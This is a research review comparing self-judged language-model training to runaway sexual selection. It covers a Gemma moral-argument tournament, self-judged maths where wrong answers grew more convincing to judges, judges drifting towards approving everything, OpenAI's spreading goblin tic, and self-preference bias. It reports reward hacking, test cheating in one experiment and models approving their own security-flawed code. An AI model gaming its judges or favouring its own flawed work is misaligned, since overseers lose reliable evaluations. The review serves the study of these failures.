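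The judge in *J-Zero* was a separate model with 8 billion weights, none of them shared with the solver. Preference and trait could still become coupled through the training labels. Suppose the judge slightly favours long answers. The solver learns to write longer ones, while the challenger, which isn't trained to answer, does not. When the solver's answer is then labelled the better of the two, the judge gets another training example in which the longer answer wins. Combined answers are also likely to be longer than single attempts. The labels never use the judge's scores directly, but the scores still affect them through the solver's answers.

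The judge improved on RM-Bench, an independent test of reward models, so it learned to do more than recognise the solver's habits. It may also have come to favour longer answers.

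## A model that judged its own moral arguments

*J-Zero* used separate models as judge and solver. In October 2026, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues published a Google DeepMind experiment on moral argument in which the same model did both jobs, and its weights changed at every training step. The researchers hoped that rewarding good arguments would improve the model's moral judgment. They tracked the style of its answers during training and tested its judging before and after.

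The model was Gemma-4 4B, a small model from Google. It trained on 156 dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*, each a conflict between two duties. A logic program checked that no action could fulfil both. Each dilemma appeared in five prompts, each telling the model to argue from a different ethical theory: Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics or social contract theory. Training went through the 780 prompts twice, with 24 updates in each pass.

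### How the tournament worked

For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers, reasoning before each one. The researchers masked the reasoning from the reward's part of the update, so the reward changed only how the model wrote the answers. The model then compared all 28 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 56 verdicts. The judging prompt listed 15 aspects of a good argument, such as whether the premises support the conclusion and whether the tone suits the issue, and included a warning against being influenced by length. Only the verdict on overall quality counted towards the reward.

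Sometimes the model preferred one answer in one order and the other answer when the order was reversed. Training counted these flips as ties, along with the ties that the model declared itself. To turn the results into scores, the researchers used a formula that allows for ties:

chance that A beats B = exp(a) ÷ (exp(a) + ν × exp(b))

Here a and b are the strengths of the two answers, and ν is a number above 1 that allows for ties. If ν were 2, two equally strong answers would each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time. With the same ν, if a were 1.39 higher than b, A would win 67% of the time, B would win 11% and the rest would be ties. Training fits the eight strengths to the results and pulls them towards a neutral value, so that an answer that beats all the others doesn't get an infinite score.

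A length penalty then lowers the scores of the longer answers:

reward = strength − 0.30 × (answer's length − group's average length) ÷ group's standard deviation

An answer one standard deviation longer than average therefore loses 0.30. Finally, training compares each answer's reward with the average of the other seven and makes the better answers more likely. A weak KL penalty (β = 0.02) uses the original model as a fixed reference.

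### The style that spread

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared first-pass and second-pass answers to each prompt on 101 features of style and layout. Words of necessity such as "must" and "should" rose by 1.01 standard deviations in the second pass. Much of the rise came from longer answers, but 0.26 standard deviations remained after adjusting for length. In a dilemma about execution, a first-pass answer based the unconditional worth of human beings on their ability to give themselves the moral law, while a second-pass answer included the claim that "we must move beyond sentimentality or utilitarian calculus".

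Words that introduce caveats ("though", "although" and "even if") became rarer under all five ethical frameworks, as did "because". But "can", "may" and "might" became more common under every framework except the Kantian one, so the model did not simply become dogmatic.

The framework made little difference to the direction of change, with 86% of the features studied moving the same way under all five frameworks. Answers to Kantian prompts even used fewer Kantian terms, down from 21.9 to 18.9 per 1,000 words. A second run on synthetic dilemmas reproduced most of the style, so the novels weren't its source. In a third run, the reward also trained the reasoning, and the style was weaker overall.

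To see whether the reward favoured this style, the researchers measured how the reward varied with each feature among the eight answers to a prompt. Of the 58 features that changed in the same direction in all three runs, half had a clear link to the reward. Of those, 82% moved in the rewarded direction, compared with about 50% expected if the reward had no influence. Words of necessity had the strongest positive link, with a slope of 0.12 per standard deviation. This slope corresponds to the push on tail length in Lande's model.

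Some features spread even if the judge doesn't prefer them. Bulleted lists became more common although the reward slightly disfavoured them. An update that encourages one habit can also encourage others that the network produces in a similar way.

### Why the answers grew despite the penalty

Answers grew from 780 words to 1,078 during training, while the reasoning before them shrank from 392 words to 265. Before the penalty, an answer one standard deviation longer than others in its group scored 0.30 standard deviations higher. The penalty reduced this difference to −0.04, so longer answers no longer had an advantage.

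But the penalty depends only on how an answer's length compares with the others in its group. Suppose eight answers average 780 words, with a standard deviation of 100. An answer of 1,078 words would lose about 0.9. If all eight later become 298 words longer, the average rises to 1,078, and an answer of that length loses nothing. Each of the eight answers gets the same penalty as before, although their average length has grown by more than a third.

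A fixed penalty per word would not solve this, because training subtracts the average reward of the other answers, so any penalty they all share cancels out. Penalizing only the words after the 900th would work differently. Most early answers would lose nothing. As answers grew longer, most would be penalized, the longest most heavily, so the pressure to be brief would increase. Natural selection on the trait in Lande's model works this way because it has a fixed optimum, which the tournament's penalty lacks.

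A group-relative penalty can still shorten answers. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) reduced the reward for correct mathematical answers that were long compared with other correct answers to the same problem. Their 7-billion-parameter model used about 50% fewer tokens on easier problems and 30% fewer on a harder set, with little or no loss of accuracy. Because the penalty is relative, it continues to favor shorter answers as the average length falls. In the moral tournament, most of the penalty went to offsetting the judge's preference for length, which left little to counter growth from other sources.

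This explains why the penalty did not stop the growth, but not what started it. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that the new style was one cause, since answers with many words such as "must" also tended to be longer. But if longer answers had been winning because they contained more of these words, the −0.04 should already include that effect. If the style lengthened answers at all, it probably did so through the way updates spread across the network.

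Masking the reasoning may have contributed, because the reward could then directly shape only the answer. In the run without masking, answers grew by 17% instead of 38%, and the reasoning grew by 47% instead of shrinking. With only one run of each kind, chance could account for some of the difference.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes a third possible cause. GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the update by its length. If a 500-word answer and a 1,000-word answer are equally bad, training discourages each word of the longer one half as strongly. Among good answers, the same division favours short ones, so the overall effect depends on the mix of good and bad answers.

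About 30% of the growth in answer length came in the second pass. Runaway growth should speed up, but the updates got smaller as training went on. The learning rate sets the size of the updates, and the published schedule implies that roughly 30% of its total also came in the second pass. By this crude measure, the pressure towards longer answers stayed about constant.

### Firmer verdicts without better judgment

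The new style carried over to other moral questions. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) includes 680 scenarios in which neither of two actions is clearly preferable, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. Swapping the order of the two options changed Gemma's verdict in 14.3% of these scenarios before training and 6.6% afterwards.

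The model also hedged less when giving advice but became somewhat more willing to accept a questionable premise. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a longboarder who asks how to become more fearless after having bad falls and nearly being hit by a car. A reply that offers tips accepts the user's framing, while one that defends the fear as reasonable challenges it. When the model graded its own replies to a set of everyday advice posts, the share that accepted the user's framing rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. A larger Gemma model with frozen weights graded much more strictly, and by its grades the share rose from 54.3% to 58.6%.

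Another test presents the same conflict once from each person's side. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) treats siding with both people as the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because the two judgments are inconsistent. Gemma sided with both in 45.3% of cases before training and 44.0% after.

Gemma's accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4% on *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025), a test with reference answers in which models choose the right moral for each of 709 fables from five options. In one fable, a crane pulls a bone from a wolf's throat and gets no reward, and the moral is to expect no reward for serving the wicked.

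A model can become firmer in its verdicts and more accepting of the user's framing without judging itself. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues gave the original model four carefully chosen examples instead of training it, the effect of option order fell to 2.1%, but acceptance of the user's framing rose to 29.0%. They suggest that a model under pressure to reach a verdict takes its premises from the prompt because that is the easiest way to reach one. The benchmark changes are therefore weak evidence of feedback between style and judge.

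### What happened to the judge

The researchers tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of arguments written and rated by people. They presented each pair in both orders and counted it as resolved if the judge chose the same argument both times.

| Judge's verdicts on human arguments | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people, on pairs resolved both before and after | 82.4% | 82.2% |
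| Unresolved pairs | 33.5% | 47.3% |
| Unresolved because the verdict changed with the order | 29.9% | 38.5% |
| Unresolved because the judge declared a tie | 3.6% | 8.8% |

The agreement figures cover only the 6,433 pairs that the judge resolved both times, which were probably easier than average. Roughly 3,500 other pairs went from resolved to unresolved, and about 1,500 went the other way.

Training therefore made the model less sensitive to order when it gave moral verdicts and more sensitive when it compared arguments. If shared weights tightly coupled the two roles, the change in one should carry over to the other. The meta-judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* also became more sensitive to order, and in neither case could the judged text be written to exploit this.

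A less stable judge should also weaken selection, since more comparisons end in ties. At the rates in the table, about 15 of 28 comparisons would be decisive, down from about 19. A runaway requires selection on the trait to strengthen. The judge could still have come to favour "must" more strongly in the comparisons it did decide, but the test on human arguments was not designed to detect this.

The human arguments were also very different from the model's own. They came from *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019), which limited contributors to between 35 and 210 characters. One highly rated entry reads "racial profiling unfairly targets minorities and the poor". The model's answers were about 1,000 words long. As a judge, the model seems to have weighed the two kinds differently. On human arguments, its overall verdict agreed most often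 with its verdict on rhetoric, meaning how persuasive and well presented an argument was. On its own answers, its overall verdict agreed least with rhetoric and depended mostly on whether the argument helped to resolve the issue reasonably. Its stable agreement with people on short arguments is therefore weak evidence about its preferences among its own long ones.

A more direct check would compare the reward's slope for words such as "must" in the first and second passes. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues report only one slope, so we cannot tell whether the preference strengthened, weakened or stayed the same. Even a steeper slope in the second pass could reflect changes in the answers as well as in the judge.

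The preference may have been there from the start. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that expressions of certainty and doubt swayed every model it tested as a judge, without any self-judged training. In its instruction-following tests, the judges preferred neutral to emphatic wording, so a preference for forceful language is not universal. But if Gemma already slightly favored "must", training could have produced the new style by exploiting that fixed preference.

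None of the three runs used a fixed judge, which would have shown whether the judge's changes mattered. The larger Gemma model could have served as one, but the researchers used it as a judge only in evaluations. Words of necessity rose by almost the same amount in all three runs, so the rise is unlikely to be a fluke, although each configuration ran only once. Training made two passes through the prompts, so any change in the judge during the first pass had only 24 more updates to affect the answers, most of them at a reduced learning rate.

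## Self-judged mathematics in which wrong answers grew more convincing

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues could not check whether the moral arguments their model favoured were right, because such arguments have no answer key. In a July 2026 study, Zhou used school mathematics, which does have one, to measure how far a model's approval of its own answers can diverge from their correctness.

Zhou trained models from the Qwen3 family on GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems. The models showed their working, but with their usual reasoning switched off. The model with 4 billion weights can solve 93% of these problems when it reasons, but it solved only about 20% in this experiment. For each training question, the model wrote four answers and judged each one without an answer key. Zhou used these judgments to form the pairs for DPO. Zhou also checked the model's answers to 1,319 separate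 test questions against the correct answers, but didn't use the results in training.

Over two rounds, the share of answers that passed the judge rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. By then the judge accepted correct answers only about six percentage points more often than wrong ones. The pass rate did not inflate this way when Zhou trained on exact matches with the answer key instead, so the judge's verdicts caused the inflation, not DPO itself.

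### The test with the original judge

The frozen copy of the original judge also accepted more wrong answers after training, so a more lenient judge doesn't fully explain the higher pass rate. The share it accepted rose from 65% to 89% for the model with 4 billion weights, and from 44% to 93% for the one with 8 billion.

Wrong answers can therefore become much more convincing without any change in preference. This is closer to sensory bias, in which males evolve to exploit a response that females already have, than to Fisher's process.

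Changes in the live judge had little chance to affect the writing, because the untrained model gave the verdicts in the first of the two rounds. Zhou also produced the effect without training. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and Zhou selected the one its judge rated highest. Choosing programs this way instead of at random widened the gap between the judge's pass rate and the share of programs that worked from 20 percentage points to 59. The share that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

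In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained models against separate judges whose weights stayed frozen. The experiments paired two small Qwen models with eight judges in 12 combinations. Acceptance rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four points. With a judge of 1 billion weights, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the judge came to accept almost everything it wrote. Training on the answer key raised the larger model's accuracy by about five points but produced no clear gain in the smaller model, so the judges may not be the reason the smaller model failed to improve.

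The judge, a model with 7 billion weights, accepted one convincing but wrong solution to a problem in which Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model solving the problem correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28. It made its only mistake in the last step, where it added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

The pattern also occurs in larger models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on harder mathematics with a weaker, frozen judge. Accuracy improved at first, then declined while the reward kept rising.

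### When the judge itself becomes more permissive

A self-judging model can also raise its reward by becoming a more lenient judge, which a frozen judge rules out. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Cohere to follow instructions such as length limits and required keywords, using its own verdicts on a checklist. Over 400 training steps, its score on a test that a program can check fell from 73.9% to 55.1%. Dash and colleagues attribute the fall to the judge drifting towards answering "yes" to every checklist item, whatever the response.

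In a separate run, a frozen copy of the starting model served as the judge, and the score after 200 steps was 73.8%. Training with that judge brought no useful improvement but did not ruin the model. The comparison is rough because the runs differed in length.

Runaway requires a stronger preference for some trait, so a judge that grows more permissive does not necessarily produce it. A judge that approves every answer has no preference among them, so it exerts no selection. The answers may then get worse because nothing rewards good ones.

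### What carried over to new questions

Zhou measured acceptance on questions that the models had not trained on, so the models cannot simply have memorised particular wrong answers that the judge liked. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied what carries over to new questions, using 814 training runs on short factual questions. On the training questions, a fixed judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. The form of the answers carried over much better. When a grader rewarded long answers, the models also wrote long answers to new questions in all eight runs.

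If mathematics works the same way, Zhou's models probably learned a general way to make solutions look sound. But facts and arithmetic may differ, and Zhou did not isolate the features that made the answers convincing.

Yue and Vance also found that a trait can become more extreme than the preference that selected for it. Their models could answer "I don't know", and the judges were somewhat doubtful about correct answers naming the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. The judges never changed, but one of the two models learned to refuse nearly all such questions. It refused between 62% and 95% of those where its own judge would have accepted its answer.

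### Other judges were fooled too

Zhou showed the 4-billion-weight model's answers to two judges from other model families, Llama and Gemma, that had taken no part in the training. Both accepted more of its wrong answers than before training, one of them 92% instead of 76%. These judges should have been harder to fool if the answers had exploited a preference that developed during the model's own training. After training, the original judge and the two outside judges all accepted a wrong answer on 255 questions where they had not all done so before. On 117 of these, none of the three had accepted the model's answer before training.

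Requiring all three judges to agree helped little. All three still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, compared with the 47% expected if their errors had been independent. The same weakness appears outside mathematics. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that, on several sets of human preferences, errors are about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same provider.

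Using the panel as the training reward made the problem worse, because the model learned to satisfy all three judges at once. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

Wang's results suggest that transfer is less general than this. Wrong answers that had fooled a Qwen judge with 1.5 billion weights hardly fooled a Llama judge at all, and those that had fooled larger Qwen judges succeeded only in part. Many judges therefore share some flaws, but not all. Judges also differed in how easily they could be fooled. Wang measured how far each moved from its initial rate of accepting wrong answers towards accepting all of them. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion weights, the Qwen judge went 37% of the way, the Llama judge 67% and the OLMo judge 85%.

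### Why the gap has a ceiling

The gap between the pass rate and accuracy cannot grow indefinitely. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, t the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Then

pass rate = a·t + (1 − a)·f

gap = pass rate − a = (1 − a)·f − a·(1 − t) ≤ 1 − a

The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything, so with accuracy at 20% it cannot exceed 80 percentage points. In Zhou's main experiment, the gap rose from 52 points to 74, which left little room for further growth. The table shows results for four sizes of Qwen3 model on a smaller set of 128 test questions, averaged over three runs.

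| Weights | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Pass rate after | Gap after (points) | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 18.0% | 15.9% | 79.4% | 63.5 | 84.1 |
| 4 billion | 30.5% | 29.9% | 90.9% | 60.9 | 70.1 |
| 8 billion | 32.0% | 33.1% | 95.1% | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| 14 billion | 42.2% | 39.1% | 92.2% | 53.1 | 60.9 |

The bound also implies that models are more at risk when their accuracy is low. A model that solves 93% of its problems can have a gap of at most 7 points, so by switching off reasoning, Zhou left far more room for inflation than these models would normally have on such easy questions. On problems near the limit of a model's ability, accuracy is low even with reasoning, so a large gap is possible there too.

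In Lande's model, by contrast, the equations don't limit tail length once a runaway begins. But the ceiling on the gap is not evidence against runaway, because it follows from arithmetic and would apply equally to a judge whose preference was growing. The ceiling limits only the share of answers that pass. Traits that help answers pass, such as length or confidence, could keep increasing after the judge accepted nearly all answers, provided something still selected for those traits.

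Zhou's training method loses much of that selection as the pass rate rises, because each training pair needs one accepted and one rejected answer to the same question. If the four answers to a question are independent, about 73% of questions yield such a pair when the judge accepts 72% of answers, but only about 22% do when it accepts 94%. The two-gene version of Fisher's process stops in a similar way once every male has the ornament.

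A judge that compares answers can still pick a winner when both are convincing, so this brake is weaker in tournaments such as the one on moral argument. Kenton and colleagues found that their model exploited the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it assessed one at a time.

### Five runs with Gemma

Zhou repeated the experiment using a Gemma model with 12 billion weights as both writer and judge. In three of five runs, the pass rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while accuracy stayed near 24%. In the other two runs, the pass rate fell slightly, to 60% and 64%.

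In the three inflated runs, the share of wrong answers accepted also rose, from 54% to between 75% and 82%. Answers grew longer, as they did under the fixed judge in Liu and colleagues' experiment, and between 40% and 44% of answers reached the length limit, up from 14%. Zhou gave the answers from two of the inflated runs and one of the other runs to a Qwen judge. It accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers from the inflated runs, up from 35% before training, but 31% of those from the other run.

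The runs may have diverged because of chance in sampling. Each round used only 128 questions with four answers each, so some runs may never have sampled enough of the convincing wrong answers for training to strengthen them. This could happen even if the judge's preference were fixed, so the divergence is not necessarily evidence of the process in Lande's model, in which small initial differences can determine whether a population runs away. The Qwen judge's verdicts support the simpler explanation, since the answers from the inflated runs had become more convincing to a judge that Gemma's training could not affect.

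### Having the judge answer first

When told to solve each problem itself and reject doubtful answers, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one under review, which remained visible. The same judge then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, and its own answers were correct 97% of the time.

The improvement makes sense if a plausible solution sways the judge before the judge has solved the problem. A judge that solves the problem independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. If it solves 93% of problems, it should accept at most about 7% of wrong answers on comparable questions.

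The remedy also prevented the inflation when used during training. The judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer and accepted that answer only if it matched its own. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in the checks, but the weakened model's accuracy hardly improved.

The judge has to be able to solve the task. On the coding problems, the gap fell from 38 to 23 points when a judge with 8 billion weights wrote its own solution first, but rose from 59 to 64 points when a judge with 1.7 billion weights did the same, because its solutions were mostly wrong.

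Some tasks need less protection because checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model on puzzles in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target, with the original model as a fixed judge. The model learned to exploit three of the four sets of judging instructions the researchers tried. With the fourth and most explicit set, it improved by about 20%, as much as a model trained with a program that checked the arithmetic.

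Both approaches rely on answers that a judge can check or match. Two good essays on the same question may have almost nothing in common, so a judge that wrote its own essay first could not easily tell whether a different one was wrong.

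## How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

Playfulness also can't be checked against an answer key. OpenAI tried to reward it when training an optional ChatGPT personality called Nerdy, and its models began to put goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The habit grew over several releases and was still growing in GPT-5.5, even though the Nerdy personality was never available with that model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward that favoured creature words and to the reuse of model-written answers as training data.

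### From one personality to the rest of ChatGPT

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, and says the increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

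GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise a few months later, and this time OpenAI found that the goblins were concentrated in responses from the Nerdy personality. Users who chose it got a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation) describing a playful, "unapologetically nerdy" mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many as the average response without the personality.

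The prompt explains some of this, since it asks for playful language. To see whether training had also contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model wrote to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than answers that did not.

This figure doesn't show how large the advantage was. Answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so the reward may not have depended on the word itself. The word could spread in either case, because training reinforces everything in a high-scoring answer. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a more extreme example, in which short bursts of random tokens, unrelated to the text before them, interrupted a model's reasoning. Training probably reinforced these bursts because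 they occurred in successful answers.

The Nerdy reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but OpenAI found that during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. The absolute increases would have been very different. For example, if mentions rose from 80 to 160 per thousand answers with the prompt, they might have risen from 1 to 2 per thousand without it. One possible reason for the similar proportions is that the model uses the same weights in both conditions, so an update that doubles the chance of a rare word under one prompt can also double it under another.

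### Why some habits spread and others stay put

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of spread in two small open models. They trained the models under a single system prompt to imitate answers containing goblins, then tested them under other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. Llama-3.1-8B mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers under that prompt and 50.5% under others.

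When the training prompt was instead the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit mostly stayed with that prompt, where goblins were about 62 percentage points more common than elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona, which it adopts without special instructions and which influences all its others. They suggest that training under a prompt close to this default changes the shared persona, while training under a more distant one has a more local effect. Across 120 trained models and four behaviours, habits tended to spread less when the training prompt was further from the default in the model's internal representations. The correlation averaged 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

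The goblins could have spread beyond Nerdy despite this evidence. Because "goblin" is such a rare word, a rise that looks negligible in these experiments could still be a large proportional increase in its use. Earlier training also matters. Models given goblin training only under persona prompts mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under those prompts and 0.4% under others. When models had already learned the habit without a system prompt, the same persona training led to rates of 72.8% and 68.0%. The earlier training accounted for 46.4% of answers under the other prompts, so the persona training added more than 20 points there, compared with almost none in models without the earlier training.

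Something similar could have happened at OpenAI. If reused answers taught one model to mention goblins by default, any further training on the Nerdy style could have spread these mentions more widely. This is speculative, because Zhao and colleagues taught the habit by imitation, not with a reward.

### The loop through training data

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that starts with a reward favouring playful answers, some of which contain a distinctive word such as "goblin". Training then makes the word more common in the model's answers. Some of these answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitation. The model trained on them uses the word even more often, and its answers can supply the next set of examples.

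A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also led OpenAI to identify "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

This loop can amplify a word even if the reward never changes. Suppose goblins appear in 1% of a model's answers, and an answer with a goblin is 1.5 times as likely as any other to become a training example. Goblins then appear in about 1.5% of the examples. If each new model reproduces that share and the same selection is repeated, the share rises to 2.2%, then 3.3%, and about 37% after ten rounds. Without selection for goblins, the share would stay at 1%, apart from chance variation. OpenAI does not say how it selected the answers it reused.

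Training on a model's outputs without such selection seldom seems to amplify a trait. Besides their DPO experiments, Roe and colleagues trained a series of fresh copies of a model, each to imitate text written by the one before it. Traits mostly persisted or faded. When the text consisted of free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs met their definition of amplification, a rise of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In a chat experiment, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned it from 24 examples but nearly vanished when it had learned it from 26. The models and datasets were much smaller than OpenAI's, but these results make continued selection by a reward an important part of any explanation.

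### The rise in GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. This drop didn't require any change in the model, because about two thirds of the goblins would have disappeared if former Nerdy users got the same kind of answers as everyone else. But GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even when OpenAI left Nerdy responses out of the comparison.

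The increase shows that the habit no longer depended on users choosing the Nerdy personality, but it doesn't show that reused answers were the cause. GPT-5.5 launched without Nerdy, but it started training before OpenAI had found the source of the goblins, so its training may have included the old Nerdy reward as well as the old examples. To separate the two causes, OpenAI could have trained one version with the reward but no creature words in its examples, and another with the old examples but no reward. It has not reported such a comparison.

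For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples containing creature words. That came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. According to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*, the instruction was never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". At least one user reported that the model kept mentioning goblins. Such an instruction can suppress a habit but doesn't change the weights that produce it. OpenAI also published a command for removing the instruction, for users who wanted the goblins back.

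Zhao and colleagues tried to contain such a habit during training by penalising the model for departing from its original answers when there was no system prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the goblin rate under other prompts from 50.5% to 6.1%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 60.1% to 64.0%. Unlike the usual KL penalty, which restrains the policy on the training prompts, this one protects its behaviour on other prompts. In a reinforcement-learning experiment on programming, it also reduced cheating on the tests from 42–55% to at most 0.2%.

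OpenAI's fixes depended on people noticing the problem. A post on the forum LessWrong, *the goblins are the paperclips*, argues that they noticed because the habit involved a single noun, which anyone can search for. A gradual change in formatting, or in how often a model uses its tools, would be much easier to miss. Even with a searchable noun, OpenAI took several months to find the cause after first measuring the habit.

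There is little public evidence on whether the fixes lasted. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research and user reports up to 1 October 2026, after OpenAI had released GPT-6 models, and found few comparable measurements for the newest models from any developer. OpenAI's September note on GPT-6's writing gave selected examples but no overall rate of tics. The paper recommends reporting both the share of responses that contain a word and the share in which it is out of place, since the second figure would distinguish unwanted goblins from those in answers about folklore.

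### Did later models come to like goblins?

The goblins are the clearest example so far of an arbitrary trait growing across generations of models. A playful answer could just as well mention badgers, much as Fisher's process could exaggerate almost any ornament. But runaway also requires the preference to grow. The Nerdy reward was a separate signal, and OpenAI does not report that it changed as goblins spread. If it stayed the same, the models were exploiting a fixed preference, and the reuse of answers may have carried the trait from one model to the next.

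The preference could have grown if OpenAI had used its later models as judges and they had come to favour goblins. No published test shows whether this happened. The closest is an informal test in another LessWrong post, *goblin mode 24 hours later*, which asked several models ten times each whether goblins were good or bad.

| Model | "Good" without a system prompt | "Good" with the Codex prompt |
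|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The answers show no steady growth in approval, and for the last two models they depend almost entirely on the prompt. The Codex prompt that told GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins was the one that made it approve of them. The models also rarely brought up goblins when asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The post took these results as evidence that training on preferences had not produced the habit, but OpenAI's account points to a training reward. A model's answers about goblins are evidently a poor guide to how often it puts them in metaphors, and they may be just as poor a guide to how it would judge an answer containing one.

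A better test would use pairs of answers with the same content, length and tone. For example, a software bug might be "a little goblin in the code" in one answer and "a little hiccup in the code" in the other. Researchers would show the same pairs in both orders to every model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, without the Nerdy prompt, and ask which answer was better. They would also need control pairs with badgers in place of goblins, in case later models chose answers with animals or colourful language more often in general. Researchers would need roughly 1,600 independent comparisons per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% between two models in how often they chose the goblin answer.

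Developers could also look for a growing preference in their training records. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes how one team improved conversational models in production, tracks features such as emojis and stock phrases in high-scoring and low-scoring answers, and checks how common they are in the model's writing after each training stage. Similar records for "goblin" would show whether the reward's preference for the word grew as the word spread or stayed constant.

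If later models did prefer goblins, researchers could test whether a stronger preference makes goblins spread faster. They could train one copy of a model on GPT-5.1's verdicts and another on GPT-5.5's, keeping both judges frozen.

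## Does a model's taste move with its writing?

Whether OpenAI's models came to prefer goblins as they wrote more of them depends on whether a model's taste is coupled to its writing. This coupling is the counterpart of the genetic correlation between an ornament and the preference for it. Early researchers studying models as judges mostly tested the simpler question of whether a model favours its own text.

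### Judges that favour their own text

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then compared its own summaries with those written by the other models or by people. The models tended to favour their own, a bias known as self-preference. GPT-4 also identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy.

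Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. The better a model became at this, the more strongly it favoured those summaries when judging quality. The training examples concerned only authorship, so this is an early sign that training a model for one task can shift its preferences in another. They acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove recognition causes self-preference.

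A model may also choose its own answer because the answer is better, or because it cannot solve the question and so judges the answers poorly. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tested the second possibility by checking whether judges made similar mistakes in favour of other models. Only 51% of the earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant, but they accounted for 89.6% of the total measured bias. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test, compared judges' choices with human ratings and with the choices of unrelated models. Most judges still favoured their own answers or those of models in the same family.

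In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models tended to rate an action, such as a code change, as safer and more correct when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when the same action appeared in a user's message. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve code containing a security flaw.

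The effect was strongest when the model had produced the action itself. Simply telling a model that it had written the code usually changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. Labels mattered more in Panickssery and colleagues' experiment. When they swapped the authors' names on one set of summaries, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured the summary with their own name on it.

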